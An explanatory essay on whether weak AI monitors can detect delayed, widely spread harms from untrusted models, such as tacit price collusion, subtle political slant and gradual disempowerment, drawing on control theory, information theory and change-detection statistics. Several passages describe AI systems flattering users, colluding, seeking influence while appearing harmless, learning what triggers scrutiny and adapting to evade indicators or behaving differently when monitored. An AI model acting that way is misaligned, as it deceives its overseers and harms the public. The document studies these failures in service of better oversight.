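# Can weak AI monitors detect delayed and diffuse harm to economies and societies?

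## Two kinds of harm and what a monitor can see

Companies that build and use advanced AI systems now rely partly on other AI systems to supervise them. A capable model writes code, answers customers or places orders, while a less capable model reads what it does and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The capable model is the *untrusted model*, because its operators cannot vouch for its intentions. The less capable model is the *weak monitor*, which the operators trust not to deceive them. The *record* is whatever they give the monitor to read, which may be one action, a conversation, a user's whole history or a stretch of market data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside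 their own companies. It adds that nearly all frontier systems come with some monitoring tools, and that these monitors are imperfect and open to attack.

How much a monitor can do depends on the kind of harm. A competent reviewer could recognise *action-level harm* from the single action that causes it. *Downstream harm* arises only through the later reactions of people, firms or markets, and is delayed, spread thinly over many people, or both.

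### What a single action reveals

Suppose the untrusted model submits a commit (a change to a program's source code) that makes the program copy customers' passwords to an outside server. The harm follows from the code itself, regardless of who the customers are or what they do next. A reviewer may miss it, since a skilled programmer can disguise such code well. But the evidence is in the code, and a reviewer in doubt can run the program in isolation and watch where the data goes.

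A reviewer who reads one message urging someone to vote for a candidate can check its facts and look for threats, flattery or missing counter-arguments. The reviewer cannot tell from the message whether the recipient changed her mind, whether she would have voted that way anyway, or whether half a million other people received something with the same slant. A false claim in the message is action-level harm, while a slow shift in what a country believes, caused by messages that are each accurate and polite, is downstream harm.

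A price carries even less information. Suppose a program that sets prices for an online shop charges $4.20 for a bag of coffee that costs the shop $3. That may be an ordinary price in a market with few sellers, or it may be a *supracompetitive price*, one above the level that competing sellers would reach if each responded only to the others' current prices. Sellers can sustain such a price through an explicit agreement or through *tacit collusion*, in which sellers or traders keep profits above the competitive level without any agreement or message between them. To tell an ordinary price from a supracompetitive one, a reviewer would need to know what rivals charge, how they would respond to a price cut, and how many customers would leave after a price increase.

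A reviewer looking at a single trade can see what the model bought or sold, how much, when and at what price, and can check the order against the firm's limits. The reviewer can tell whether the trade is part of a pattern in which several traders avoid competing with each other only by looking at the sequence of all their trades. Casper and colleagues list financial trading agents among the AI systems that now interact strategically with one another, and undesirable collusion among the resulting risks. They note that researchers have made progress on such risks in simpler multi-agent systems, but that nobody has yet applied those techniques to frontier models.

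### Two questions that people often run together

Whether a harm sits in a few actions or spreads over many is a separate question from whether a competent reviewer could recognise any one of those actions as harmful. All four combinations are possible. Saying that bad code is concentrated and bad persuasion is spread out mixes the two questions.

| | A reviewer could recognise one action as harmful | No single action looks harmful |
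|---|---|---|
| **Harm sits in a few actions** | A commit that sends customers' passwords to an outside server | A sell order of ordinary size that sets off a crash, because many other traders' programs sell whenever the price dips |
| **Harm spreads over many actions** | A chatbot that encourages self-harm in a small share of its conversations | A slight political slant across millions of accurate answers; prices a few per cent too high at thousands of shops |

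Something similar to the chatbot example happened in April 2025. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to catch excessive flattery in GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the model affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Like the political slant, this harm was spread over many conversations, but a careful person would probably have seen it by reading one of the bad ones, whereas they could not detect the slant from a single answer.

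### The low-stakes argument

In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people want), gave a reason to think that widely spread harm is the easier case. He called a situation "low-stakes" if no small number of decisions matters much. A model in such a situation can do serious damage only through many decisions, so its operators have time to review a sample of what it does, score the sample, retrain the model on the scores and repeat. They do not have to foresee every strange situation. When one arrives, the model may behave badly for a while, and then retraining corrects it. By contrast, malicious code in a bank's payment system might do serious damage before the operators could retrain the model.

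The argument has a mathematical form, which Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate with three quantities. The first, ρ, is an upper limit on how much any single decision can change the total value of the outcome. The second, k, is the latency: how long the model keeps acting before its operators retrain it. The third, T, is the total number of time steps. Stakes are low when the product ρk, roughly the damage the model can do between one retraining and the next, is small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training objective, the model's total shortfall against a fully aligned system then stays within a constant multiple of

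ρk√T.

The limit on the total loss grows with the square root of the number of steps. Taking four times as many steps doubles that limit, so the limit on the average loss per step halves. The known proofs cover simpler learning problems than training neural networks, though Christiano expected something similar to hold for neural networks too.

Much depends on the words "perfect training objective", because sampling helps only if the reviewer can recognize a bad decision in the sample. A reviewer who reads enough conversations from the chatbot that encourages self-harm will find bad ones, and developers can then retrain it. But a reviewer who judges ten thousand of the slanted answers one at a time will pass them all. Retraining on those verdicts leaves the slant in place and may even reinforce it.

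Buhl and colleagues meet this problem in their own setting, a model that carries out AI research inside a company. Their main worry is that the model produces harmful outputs exactly where human judgement cannot catch them, so that the errors that slip through add up to a coordinated plan. They also mention errors that are "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful", and think that catching them may require methods other than the one they propose. Their case is still plausible because the model works in a data centre with no outside connection and its questions exclude value judgements. The operators also reset the data centre regularly, which limits how many coordinated actions the model can complete. None of these conditions holds for a model that sets prices or talks to the public.

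Delay affects another part of the formula, k. Christiano defined the value of a decision to include all its consequences, and he acknowledged that it may take years to learn whether a decision was good. *Detection delay* is the time between the start of a harm and the moment a monitor can report it with a stated rate of false alarms. Operators cannot train away a harm that nobody has detected, so k in effect includes the detection delay. If an opinion shift takes two years to become measurable, then k covers two years of messages, and ρk can be large even though ρ is tiny. By then the shift may also be hard to reverse. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a world that has delegated so much work to AI systems that people eventually cannot undo the change.

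### Slow failure

Two years before he made the low-stakes argument, Christiano described how such a harm might unfold. *What failure looks like* (2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many persuasion strategies and keep the ones that work, but someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her can't do the same, because no quick measurement shows success. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it favours goals that are easy to measure. Over time the measures stop reflecting what people wanted them to track. Companies raise profits by manipulating their customers, and police forces bring down complaints by suppressing them. People notice this and repair the measures for a while, but the repairs eventually become too complicated for human reasoning. Christiano doubted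 that there would be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

Monitoring outcomes may not overcome the limits of reading single actions. A monitor could watch an *outcome indicator*, a measured quantity, such as a profit margin or an opinion score, that would move if the harm occurred. But in Christiano's story the AI systems optimise these indicators, so reported crime falls while actual crime may not.

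The second half of *What failure looks like* concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake and look harmless while they gather it. Christiano argued that any attempt to suppress these systems depends on the suppressor knowing or understanding something they do not, and that they can avoid detection once they can outthink the suppressor. A weak monitor is less capable than the untrusted model, but it may still have information that the model lacks.

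The 2019 essay is compatible with the 2021 low-stakes argument, though it sounds much gloomier. The low-stakes argument sets aside every difficulty except finding a good objective to train on, and the 2019 essay describes a world where nobody found one. Christiano connected the two in 2021, writing that even if every single decision was low-stakes, a situation could deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces, none of which people understand.

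In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could cause this kind of harm without any system scheming. They give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. People deliberately steer these institutions by voting and by choosing what to buy. The institutions also need human work and thought to function, which forces them to keep people reasonably well off. In the United States, payments for labour have made up around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI systems take over the work, both reasons weaken, and the institutions can drift away from what people want even while every AI system follows its instructions. Changes in one institution can also reinforce changes in another, as when companies use economic power to get favourable laws, which then give them more economic power.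 A monitor that compared each action with the model's instructions would correctly find no violation.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose watching indicators such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the proportion of popular content that people create. They concede that many of these institutions have no outside reference point for measuring the drift. In one of their scenarios, the economy booms by every traditional measure, which masks people's loss of influence.

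This is all argument rather than observation, and it has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume, openly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalls, the end state that Kulveit and colleagues fear may never come. The monitor would still face the same difficulty, because it arises wherever many harmless-looking decisions add up. Thousands of shops with fairly simple pricing software could produce it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event, and concludes that much of the work of managing it has to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met.

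### What hides the harm, and three reasons for missing it

Four features hide downstream harm from a monitor: delay, thin spread, dependence on how others react, and an unknown counterfactual.

Because the harm is delayed, a monitor that has to pass or block a message today cannot wait for the election. How soon people notice a harm depends partly on where they look. Casper and colleagues cite an analysis of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, in which talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists first reported the story. This early sign was public but ambiguous, since growth in the number of users could also have produced more posts of every kind.

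Thin spread means the effect on each person is smaller than the ordinary differences between people, so only a large sample can reveal it. When the harm consists of rare bad cases, the *base rate*, or the share of all reviewed cases that are harmful, also matters. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million conversations, it flags 90 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its alarms are false.

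The $4.20 coffee price is hard to judge because its harm depends on how rivals react. It does lasting damage if they match it and very little if they undercut it, and the monitor reads the price before they have responded.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the AI system's actions. Opinions shift and prices rise for many reasons, and even a complete record of what happened does not include the counterfactual.

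A monitor can miss a harm for three reasons, each with a different remedy. It may be too weak to find evidence that is in the record, and a more capable monitor would find it. The evidence may instead be missing from the record because it lies in other users' conversations or in rivals' prices, so that any monitor would need a fuller record to find it. Or nobody may know what would have happened without the AI. Better monitors and longer records won't solve that problem, and somebody has to find a comparison, such as similar people who never used the assistant or similar towns where shopkeepers still set prices by hand.

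Operators could tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time, but the changes tend to happen together. EleutherAI, a research organisation, built a mathematical model of the contest between oversight and uncooperative AI systems. The model predicts that newer audits will find more misbehaviour than earlier audits found in the same AI system, and EleutherAI found some support for this in the reports that the AI company Anthropic publishes about its systems. Such a result suggests that the earlier auditing was too weak, but a newer audit usually brings new test situations as well as better judgement, so it also improves the record. EleutherAI counts as misbehaviour only what a sufficiently mature audit would flag, which leaves out harm that no audit of the system's own behaviour could show. Even with that restriction, every good course of events in its simulations has a bad one that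 looks almost the same from outside.

One harm can involve all three causes. A monitor that reads the slanted assistant's answers one at a time misses the slant because its record contains too little information. Given a million answers, the monitor may still fail to detect that the assistant always leaves out a particular argument, though a stronger model might succeed. The stronger model could then report the slant with confidence but still be unable to determine whether the slant had changed any votes.

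## Theory: must a monitor understand the society it watches?

A monitor seemingly can't work out how a political slant affected voters without understanding how people form opinions, whom they talk to and what else they read. According to an old argument from science and engineering, nobody can control any complicated system without a model of it. If this also applies to monitors, a weak monitor is very unlikely to catch downstream harm, because economies and electorates are among the most complicated systems and the untrusted AI model probably understands both better than the monitor does.

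### The argument that it must

Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, explained why societies are hard to analyse in *Science and Complexity* (1948). Physicists before 1900 mostly solved problems with two, three or four variables, such as the path of one ball on a billiard table. With ten or fifteen balls, the calculation becomes unmanageable. With millions, it becomes easier again, because statistics can give the average number of balls that hit a stretch of rail each second, though not the path of any particular ball. Weaver called such problems "disorganized complexity". A life insurer can likewise predict how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones.

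These averages hold only while the balls move in a disorderly way. They fail if someone lines the balls up parallel to one rail and sends them off side by side, because the balls then never collide. Weaver used the term *organized complexity* for problems in which many factors depend on one another in an orderly way, such as the price of wheat, the stability of a currency and the behaviour of a group of manufacturers. He wrote that for such problems "something more is needed than the mathematics of averages".

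Monitoring the chatbot that encourages self-harm in a small share of its conversations is similar to the insurer's problem. One conversation has little effect on the next, so a monitor can estimate the rate of bad ones from a sample. Sellers that respond to one another's prices are more like the row of balls. But Weaver was describing a gap in the methods of his time, which he expected computers and mixed teams of specialists to help close. He did not prove that anyone needs a full theory of the wheat market to notice that something has gone wrong in it.

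W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), made the argument quantitative. His *law of requisite variety* concerns a regulator, meaning anything that tries to hold an outcome steady against disturbances. Variety is the number of different states that something can take, which one can count in bits: two states are 1 bit, four are 2 bits, eight are 3 bits. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference article, gives the law as

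V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the regulator's responses and V(E) the variety of the outcomes. K stands for buffering, the variety that the system absorbs passively, as thick walls do for the temperature of a room.

Suppose eight kinds of disturbance can hit a market (3 bits), the regulator has two responses (1 bit), and there is no buffering. Then V(E) is at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits, which means at least four distinct outcomes. Counting gives the same result, because the regulator must use at least one of its two responses for four or more of the disturbances, and Ashby assumed that the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes. The regulator would need eight responses to hold the market to a single outcome.

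A monitor that can only pass or block an action has far fewer responses than a society has possible disturbances. Under Ashby's law, this is a problem when different disturbances need different responses, but they don't always. If all eight disturbances come from one pricing program, a single response, switching it off, might end them all.

Ashby and Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, made the boldest version of the argument. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), they set out to show that model-making is necessary rather than optional. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. The wind, the light and the bird's angle are the disturbances, the hunter's brain is the regulator, and the bird and gun are the system. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero when the outcome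 is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more varied. The best regulator makes this entropy as small as possible.

The proof starts with a regulator that already achieves the lowest possible entropy. If, in some state of the system, it sometimes made one response and sometimes another, with different results, then shifting probability towards whichever result is already more common would make the outcomes less varied. That would lower the entropy further, which is impossible. All the responses the regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same result, so its designer can keep one and drop the rest without changing the results. The regulator's response is then a fixed function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system.

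### What the proof delivers

The paper's title is broader than its proof, which covers only the simplest of the best regulators. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other regulators can do just as well without being models, and that these are merely more complicated than they need to be.

Their definition of a model is also loose. It includes any fixed function from states to responses, even a lookup table that predicts nothing or a function that ignores most of the differences between states. Their measure of success rewards consistent outcomes, even bad ones, so an air traffic controller who made every landing end in an identical crash would score perfectly. The most important gap for monitoring may be that the proof lets the regulator's response depend on the exact state of the system, while a monitor has only a record of that state.

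Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, likewise judges that the 1970 proof "does not clearly deliver the headline claim". He points to a related but more rigorous result in control engineering, the internal model principle. Under stated conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. The classical version covers linear systems, and nobody expects a monitor to cancel anything perfectly. Ruffini's own theorem is more general but weaker. Roughly, the more a regulator simplifies what the world produces, the more likely it is that the two share more than a little information. Even measuring that simplification requires a counterfactual comparison with the same world when the regulator is off.

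Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, using a different definition of having a model. They consider a deterministic agent and environment that change in discrete steps, and a set of acceptable states. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, the two together stay within the acceptable states forever. An outside observer can then always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment. These beliefs change consistently with what the agent senses, and according to them its goal is always met. Conversely, any agent that can be interpreted this way is a good regulator.

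For example, a thermostat might have to keep a room between 19 and 25 °C, where the room is always between 20 and 23 °C while the heater is on and between 21 and 24 °C while it is off. An observer can treat each setting as the thermostat's belief that the room is within the corresponding range. When a new reading turns the heater on or off, someone who knew the room's physics could accept the change in belief, because the new belief may lose some detail but doesn't rule out any temperature that is still possible.

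The model therefore belongs to the observer as much as to the thermostat, and it may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues note that their theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the belief that an observer can attribute to it never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one has a model in a much richer sense. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion that a designer has to begin by building a model. Since even a doorstop satisfies the theorem, the theorem does not set a minimum level of intelligence for a monitor.

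### Noticing is easier than steering

A more basic problem with applying these theorems to monitors is that they concern regulators. A regulator has to keep a system in a good state, whereas a monitor only has to notice when the system leaves one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) applies Ashby's ideas to how people could lose control to AI, and divides control into sensing, deciding and intervening. Monitoring is mainly sensing. It can fail, for instance, when measurements are too coarse or an indicator lags behind events, but it does not require a separate remedy for every disturbance.

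A weak monitor could detect a change in an outcome indicator without knowing its cause, which would take arithmetic more than a theory of society. A thermostat responds to a cold room whether someone has left a window open or the insulation has failed. Similarly, a statistics office can report that coffee costs 8% more than last year without knowing whether frost, wages or collusion caused the increase.

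The drawback of this simplicity is delay. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby analysed regulators that learn about a disturbance only from its effect on the outcome. Such a regulator can never be perfect, because if it kept the outcome perfectly steady, it would get no information about the disturbance. But it can use small errors to prevent large ones. Conant and Ashby use a cow to illustrate the difference between reacting to an outcome and reacting to its cause. A centre in the cow's brain generates heat only after the blood has cooled, whereas nerves in its skin detect icy air, so it can start warming itself before its blood temperature falls. A monitor that watches an indicator is like the centre in the brain. Its delay may be acceptable for price rises, which can be reversed, but much more serious for harm to an election, which will not be rerun.

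The other difficulty is choosing what to compare the indicator with. Somebody sets a thermostat's target temperature, but nobody can look up the price that competing shops would have charged for coffee. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Kansas City Fed's Jackson Hole symposium, helps describe this difficulty by defining understanding relative to a question. Someone understands a phenomenon well enough to answer a question if learning more true facts about how it works would not change the answer. Drug companies sold aspirin from 1899, but scientists explained how it works only in 1971. The explanation did not change how doctors prescribed it, so by this definition society already understood aspirin well enough for that purpose.

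By the same standard, a monitor with reliable sales data may understand enough to answer "Has the average margin risen?" It needs to understand much more to answer "Would the margin be lower without the pricing program?", because the answer depends on how rivals and customers would have behaved. Conant and Ashby's argument therefore loses most of its force when the monitor only has to notice a departure, though it keeps some when the monitor has to explain one.

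### The limit for every monitor

However intelligent the monitor is, it can't get more out of a record than the record contains. Information theorists call the exact version of this statement the *data-processing inequality*. *Mutual information*, written I, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the monitor's verdict depends on the harm only through the record, then

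I(harm; verdict) ≤ I(harm; record).

If the right-hand side is zero, the left-hand side is also zero. Ashby described the same limit in 1956, when he wrote that a regulator has only the information that "survives the transmission". In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), he connected his law with a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about how much error a correction channel can remove.

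Zero information means that a monitor cannot raise its rate of correct alarms without raising its rate of false ones equally. Suppose every coffee price is exactly as common in markets where sellers tacitly collude as in markets where they compete. A monitor that reads a single price and raises an alarm in 80% of the colluding markets will then also raise one in 80% of the competitive markets. No model, however capable, could do better with that price than by raising alarms at random.

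A record that contains little information also limits how well any monitor can detect harm. Suppose the record shows only whether one price exceeds $4, which happens in 60% of colluding markets and 50% of competitive ones. Then no monitor's rate of correct alarms can exceed its rate of false alarms by more than 10 percentage points. To do better, the operators need a longer or more detailed record.

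A monitor can fall short of the ceiling that the inequality sets. An encrypted message may contain a full confession, but a reader without the key cannot understand it. A monitor that misses evidence present in the record is too weak, and a stronger one can help by bringing outside knowledge that links the record to its consequences. Suppose an assistant advises thousands of customers of one bank to move their savings by Friday, in separate conversations that never mention a bank run. A monitor that knows how bank runs start can recognise the danger before Friday, while one without this knowledge may see only prudent financial advice.

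Understanding society is especially useful for reducing detection delay, because it lets a monitor reason from causes. Experiments are needed to find out how well AI judges apply this knowledge when the evidence is scattered.

A stronger monitor may also know facts about the particular case, such as a frost that damaged the coffee harvest. These facts enlarge the record, so the inequality then applies to the record and the extra facts together. Neither kind of knowledge settles the counterfactual completely. For example, a monitor may know that similar messages have shifted votes in the past, but it can still only estimate what the present ones will do.

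### When the model understands more than its monitor

Brunnermeier is concerned with AI agents that study the people and institutions watching them, unlike the passive systems discussed so far. He calls understanding *asymmetric* when one side can reliably anticipate how the other will respond, but the other side's best account of the first is systematically wrong. AI agents learn from a vast amount of human writing, including central banks' speeches and minutes, but people cannot translate the agents' learned decision rules into human concepts. An agent might therefore learn which transactions trigger scrutiny, which tests are predictable and which variables the authorities have left out of their models.

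Brunnermeier illustrates this with the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake, and its value became clear only later. Brunnermeier fears that AI traders could similarly manoeuvre a central bank into a position where it has to lend, and that the bank would recognise the trap only afterwards.

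The concern applies directly to a weak monitor. Brunnermeier suggests that supervisors should instead have a more capable model than any that companies release. But he presents all this as a speculative and extreme scenario to prepare for, and thinks that the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. He also notes that an opaque system does not necessarily understand anything. An erratic system may confuse its monitor without being able to predict what the monitor will do.

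Brunnermeier writes that gaming by market participants could not be detected even afterwards, but elsewhere that a central bank would recognise a trap afterwards. The Go example supports only the second, milder claim. Commentators came to understand the move because they could see the whole board and the game had a clear winner. A monitor of markets or opinions often has neither advantage. It would then miss the harm, even if the AI system's reasoning were simple, because records were missing or the counterfactual was unknown.

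When collusion leaves no messages and no intention that investigators could interpret, Brunnermeier proposes attaching liability to outcomes and reversing the burden of proof. This applies detection without understanding to law. A court would not need to know what the traders were thinking, but it would still need a standard for what profits they should have made.

### When the model adapts to the indicator

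The most serious objection to relying on indicators is that they may stop working once somebody acts on them. According to *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In Christiano's story, for example, police forces bring down complaints by suppressing them.

Brunnermeier gives an example from finance. Suppose a bank tells a trading system to maximise returns while keeping a low value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on, say, 1% of days. Value-at-risk does not depend on how large the losses are on those days. If one position loses $1 million and another loses $1 billion, each on one day in 200, neither loss affects value-at-risk because both occur on fewer than 1% of days. The system may move towards the more dangerous position without raising the portfolio's value-at-risk, even if it does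 not intend to deceive anyone.

The *Lucas critique*, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is that predictions based on a relationship estimated under one policy may fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Suppose colluding sellers have changed their prices less often than competing sellers, and an authority begins to investigate shops with unusually steady prices. Pricing programs that learn from the investigations might add small random price changes and keep their margins. The price record would then no longer contain the information that distinguished colluding sellers from competing ones, so a stronger monitor reading the same record would do no better.

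Economists usually respond to the Lucas critique by modelling the goals and constraints behind people's behaviour, because they expect these to stay the same when policy changes. Brunnermeier argues that the critique "bites twice" with AI agents, because they adapt faster than people and because nobody can read their goals from their internal parameters.

But an intelligent system in the market can make an indicator fail only if the monitor's verdicts influence the system's behaviour. This happens if the system learns from the verdicts or infers what triggers alarms, or if developers keep the versions that avoid alarms. Simple pricing software that nobody adjusts in response to the monitor will not adapt to it.

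Operators can also make the monitor's checks harder to predict. Brunnermeier expects AI agents to work out any hidden rule from an authority's past behaviour, and regards only genuine randomness as robust. He similarly worries that AI traders could learn to deliberately trigger circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. Random audits help less if a model can recognise them from other clues. Brunnermeier cites controlled tests in which some models changed their behaviour when they found signs of monitoring, though these tests do not show how common this is in ordinary use.

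Finally, the system must be able to improve the indicator while still causing the harm. This is easy with value-at-risk and much harder with the full amount that customers pay, including fees, for goods of unchanged quality. If an authority independently collects data on those payments, a seller can lower the measured total only by charging customers less. Opinion scores are easier to evade, because a model could change people's minds about something the survey does not ask about.

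## Theory: how much data a small, widely spread effect requires

When an AI system has a small effect on each person or market, a monitor may need data on a great many people or days to tell the effect from ordinary variation. Statisticians can calculate roughly how many.

### Comparing two groups

Suppose an assistant slants its answers about a tax proposal. Researchers ask a group of people who used the assistant and a similar group who did not to rate their support for the proposal from 0 to 100, then compare the two groups' averages. The ratings have a *standard deviation* (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 30 points.

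The averages would differ a little by chance even if the assistant had no effect. The typical size of this chance difference is the *standard error*. With n people in each group, it equals the standard deviation times √(2/n), so the researchers need four times as many people to halve it.

Researchers usually set two requirements. *5% significance* means that they wrongly report an effect in only 5% of the studies where none exists. To achieve this, they report a difference only if it exceeds about 2 standard errors. *80% power* means that they detect a real effect in 80% of studies. The true effect then has to exceed the 2-standard-error threshold by another 0.84 standard errors, which makes about 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives

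n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / effect)²

people in each group. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, urged his fellow statisticians to memorise this rule for meetings where they had no computer.

If the assistant shifts support by 3 points, the researchers need 16 × (30/3)² = 1,600 people per group to detect the shift. Detecting a half-point shift, which is a sixth as large, takes 36 times as many people, or 57,600 per group.

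Stricter standards increase the required sample by less than that. For 95% power and 1% significance, Lehr's table replaces the 16 with 36. He also notes that the 16 becomes 8 when researchers compare a single group with a known value. If researchers somehow knew what the average rating would have been without the assistant, they would therefore need no second group and only a quarter as many people in total.

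The rule's estimate is only as accurate as the guesses that go into it. *Sample size calculations*, an article in the medical journal *Open Heart*, applied the rule to blood pressure studies. Plausible values for the effect and the standard deviation gave anything from 75 to 4,624 patients per group. Someone looking for an unknown slant in an AI system would probably have even less idea of the effect's size.

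### The case of advertising

Advertisers face the same difficulty, since they try to influence millions of people slightly. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 online experiments by large American retailers and financial firms, which spent $2.8 million on the advertisements. The experimenters randomly chose who would see an advertisement and could track each person's later purchases, including purchases in physical shops for most of the retailers. A monitor of public opinion will rarely have data this good.

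The typical retail campaign cost $0.14 per person. Customers spent $7 on average during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot. For the retailer to earn a 25% return, the campaign had to raise sales by $0.35 per person. That is 5% of average sales but less than 1/200 of the standard deviation.

Detecting an effect of this size requires about 735,000 people per group, according to Lehr's rule. Lewis and Rao calculated that an experiment with 200,000 people in total would detect it 26% of the time, and one with 2 million about 95%.

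Even the larger experiment would show only that the advertisements had some effect. Just three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to do the same for a 10% return. In the published version of the paper, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return on investment is more than 100 percentage points wide, so a campaign that lost half its cost and one that earned a healthy profit could easily produce the same data.

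Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. Shoppers' spending also varies unusually widely, with a standard deviation about ten times the average. Opinion ratings vary much less, so a monitor of opinion might need fewer people than an advertiser does, if it can get them to answer a survey.

### Watching one series over time

A monitor often has no experiment to analyse and no known start date for any harm, so it has to check new data each day and decide whether to raise an alarm. In 1954, E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published a method for this called *CUSUM* (short for "cumulative sum").

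Suppose a monitor records the average profit margin in a market every day. It knows the margin's normal average and standard deviation, and it wants to detect a lasting rise of 0.1 standard deviations. Every day, it takes four steps:

1. It measures how far the margin is above or below the normal average, in standard deviations. Call this x.
2. It calculates a score, 0.1x − 0.005. This is the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the day's margin would be after the rise, divided by how probable it would be before.
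3. It adds the score to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it has become negative.
4. It raises an alarm if the total has reached a fixed threshold.

A margin one standard deviation above normal adds 0.095 to the total, and a perfectly normal margin subtracts 0.005. The average score is −0.005 before the rise, so the total keeps falling back to zero, and +0.005 afterward, so the total tends to climb. Without the reset, years of normal days would build up a large negative total that later scores would first have to cancel.

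A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated series that shifts by 0.1 standard deviations after 500 observations. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the shift 60 observations later, but a threshold of 1 would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

The average score after the change is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how much evidence of the change one observation provides on average. For a shift of δ standard deviations in normally distributed data, it is δ²/2, or 0.005 in this example. When false alarms are very rare, the average delay is

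detection delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / Kullback-Leibler divergence.

If the operators accept one false alarm per 10,000 days, the logarithm is about 9.2. The delay is then 9.2 / 0.005, or about 1,840 days (five years).

For small shifts, this approximation greatly overstates the delay. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) calculated the delays numerically in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*. At the same rate of false alarms, CUSUM takes 605 days on average to detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations if the shift begins at the worst moment, when the running total is zero.

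| Lasting shift (standard deviations) | Delay from the approximation | Delay that Moustakides and colleagues calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 days | 15 days |
| 0.5 | 74 days | 49 days |
| 0.1 | 1,840 days | 605 days |
| 0.01 | 184,000 days | 5,640 days |

The approximation is wrong because it assumes a threshold of 9.2. As *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains, the time between false alarms grows in proportion to e raised to the power of the threshold, but the constant of proportionality need not be close to 1. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the constant is about 200, so a threshold of 3.9 is high enough.

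The smallest shift in the table is nearly undetectable in practice. The alarm comes after about 5,640 days on average when the harm is present and after 10,000 days when it is not, so an alarm is only weak evidence of harm.

A more capable monitor could not do much better with the same data. Moustakides and colleagues note that, by a standard worst-case measure, no method with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter delay than CUSUM. This holds if the observations are independent and the monitor knows their distribution before and after the change. For a shift that begins long after monitoring starts, the best method is the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, but it only reduces the average delay from CUSUM's 531 days to 516.

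### Watching many series

More data shortens the delay far more than a better method does. Suppose the monitor has daily margins from 1,000 independent markets, and all of them rise by 0.1 standard deviations on the same day. The divergences from the markets add up to 1,000 × 0.005 = 5, so the approximate delay falls from five years to about two days. *Quickest Change Detection of a Markov Process Across a Sensor Array* (2008) derives a similar formula for a network of sensors, in which the divergence is multiplied by the number of sensors.

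Real markets are not independent, because a frost or a change in interest rates affects many of them at once. Suppose the correlation between any two of the series is 0.01, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they move in lockstep. A correlation this weak would be hard to notice between two markets, but it makes the variance of the average across all 1,000 markets 1 + 999 × 0.01 ≈ 11 times as large. The 1,000 series then provide only as much evidence as about 91 independent ones, and the delay is about 20 days.

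Adding markets hardly helps at this point. With a correlation of 0.01, even a million series are equivalent to fewer than 100 independent ones, and the detection delay stays above 18 days. The shared disturbances do not average out, much as statistical averages no longer describe Weaver's billiard balls when they all move together.

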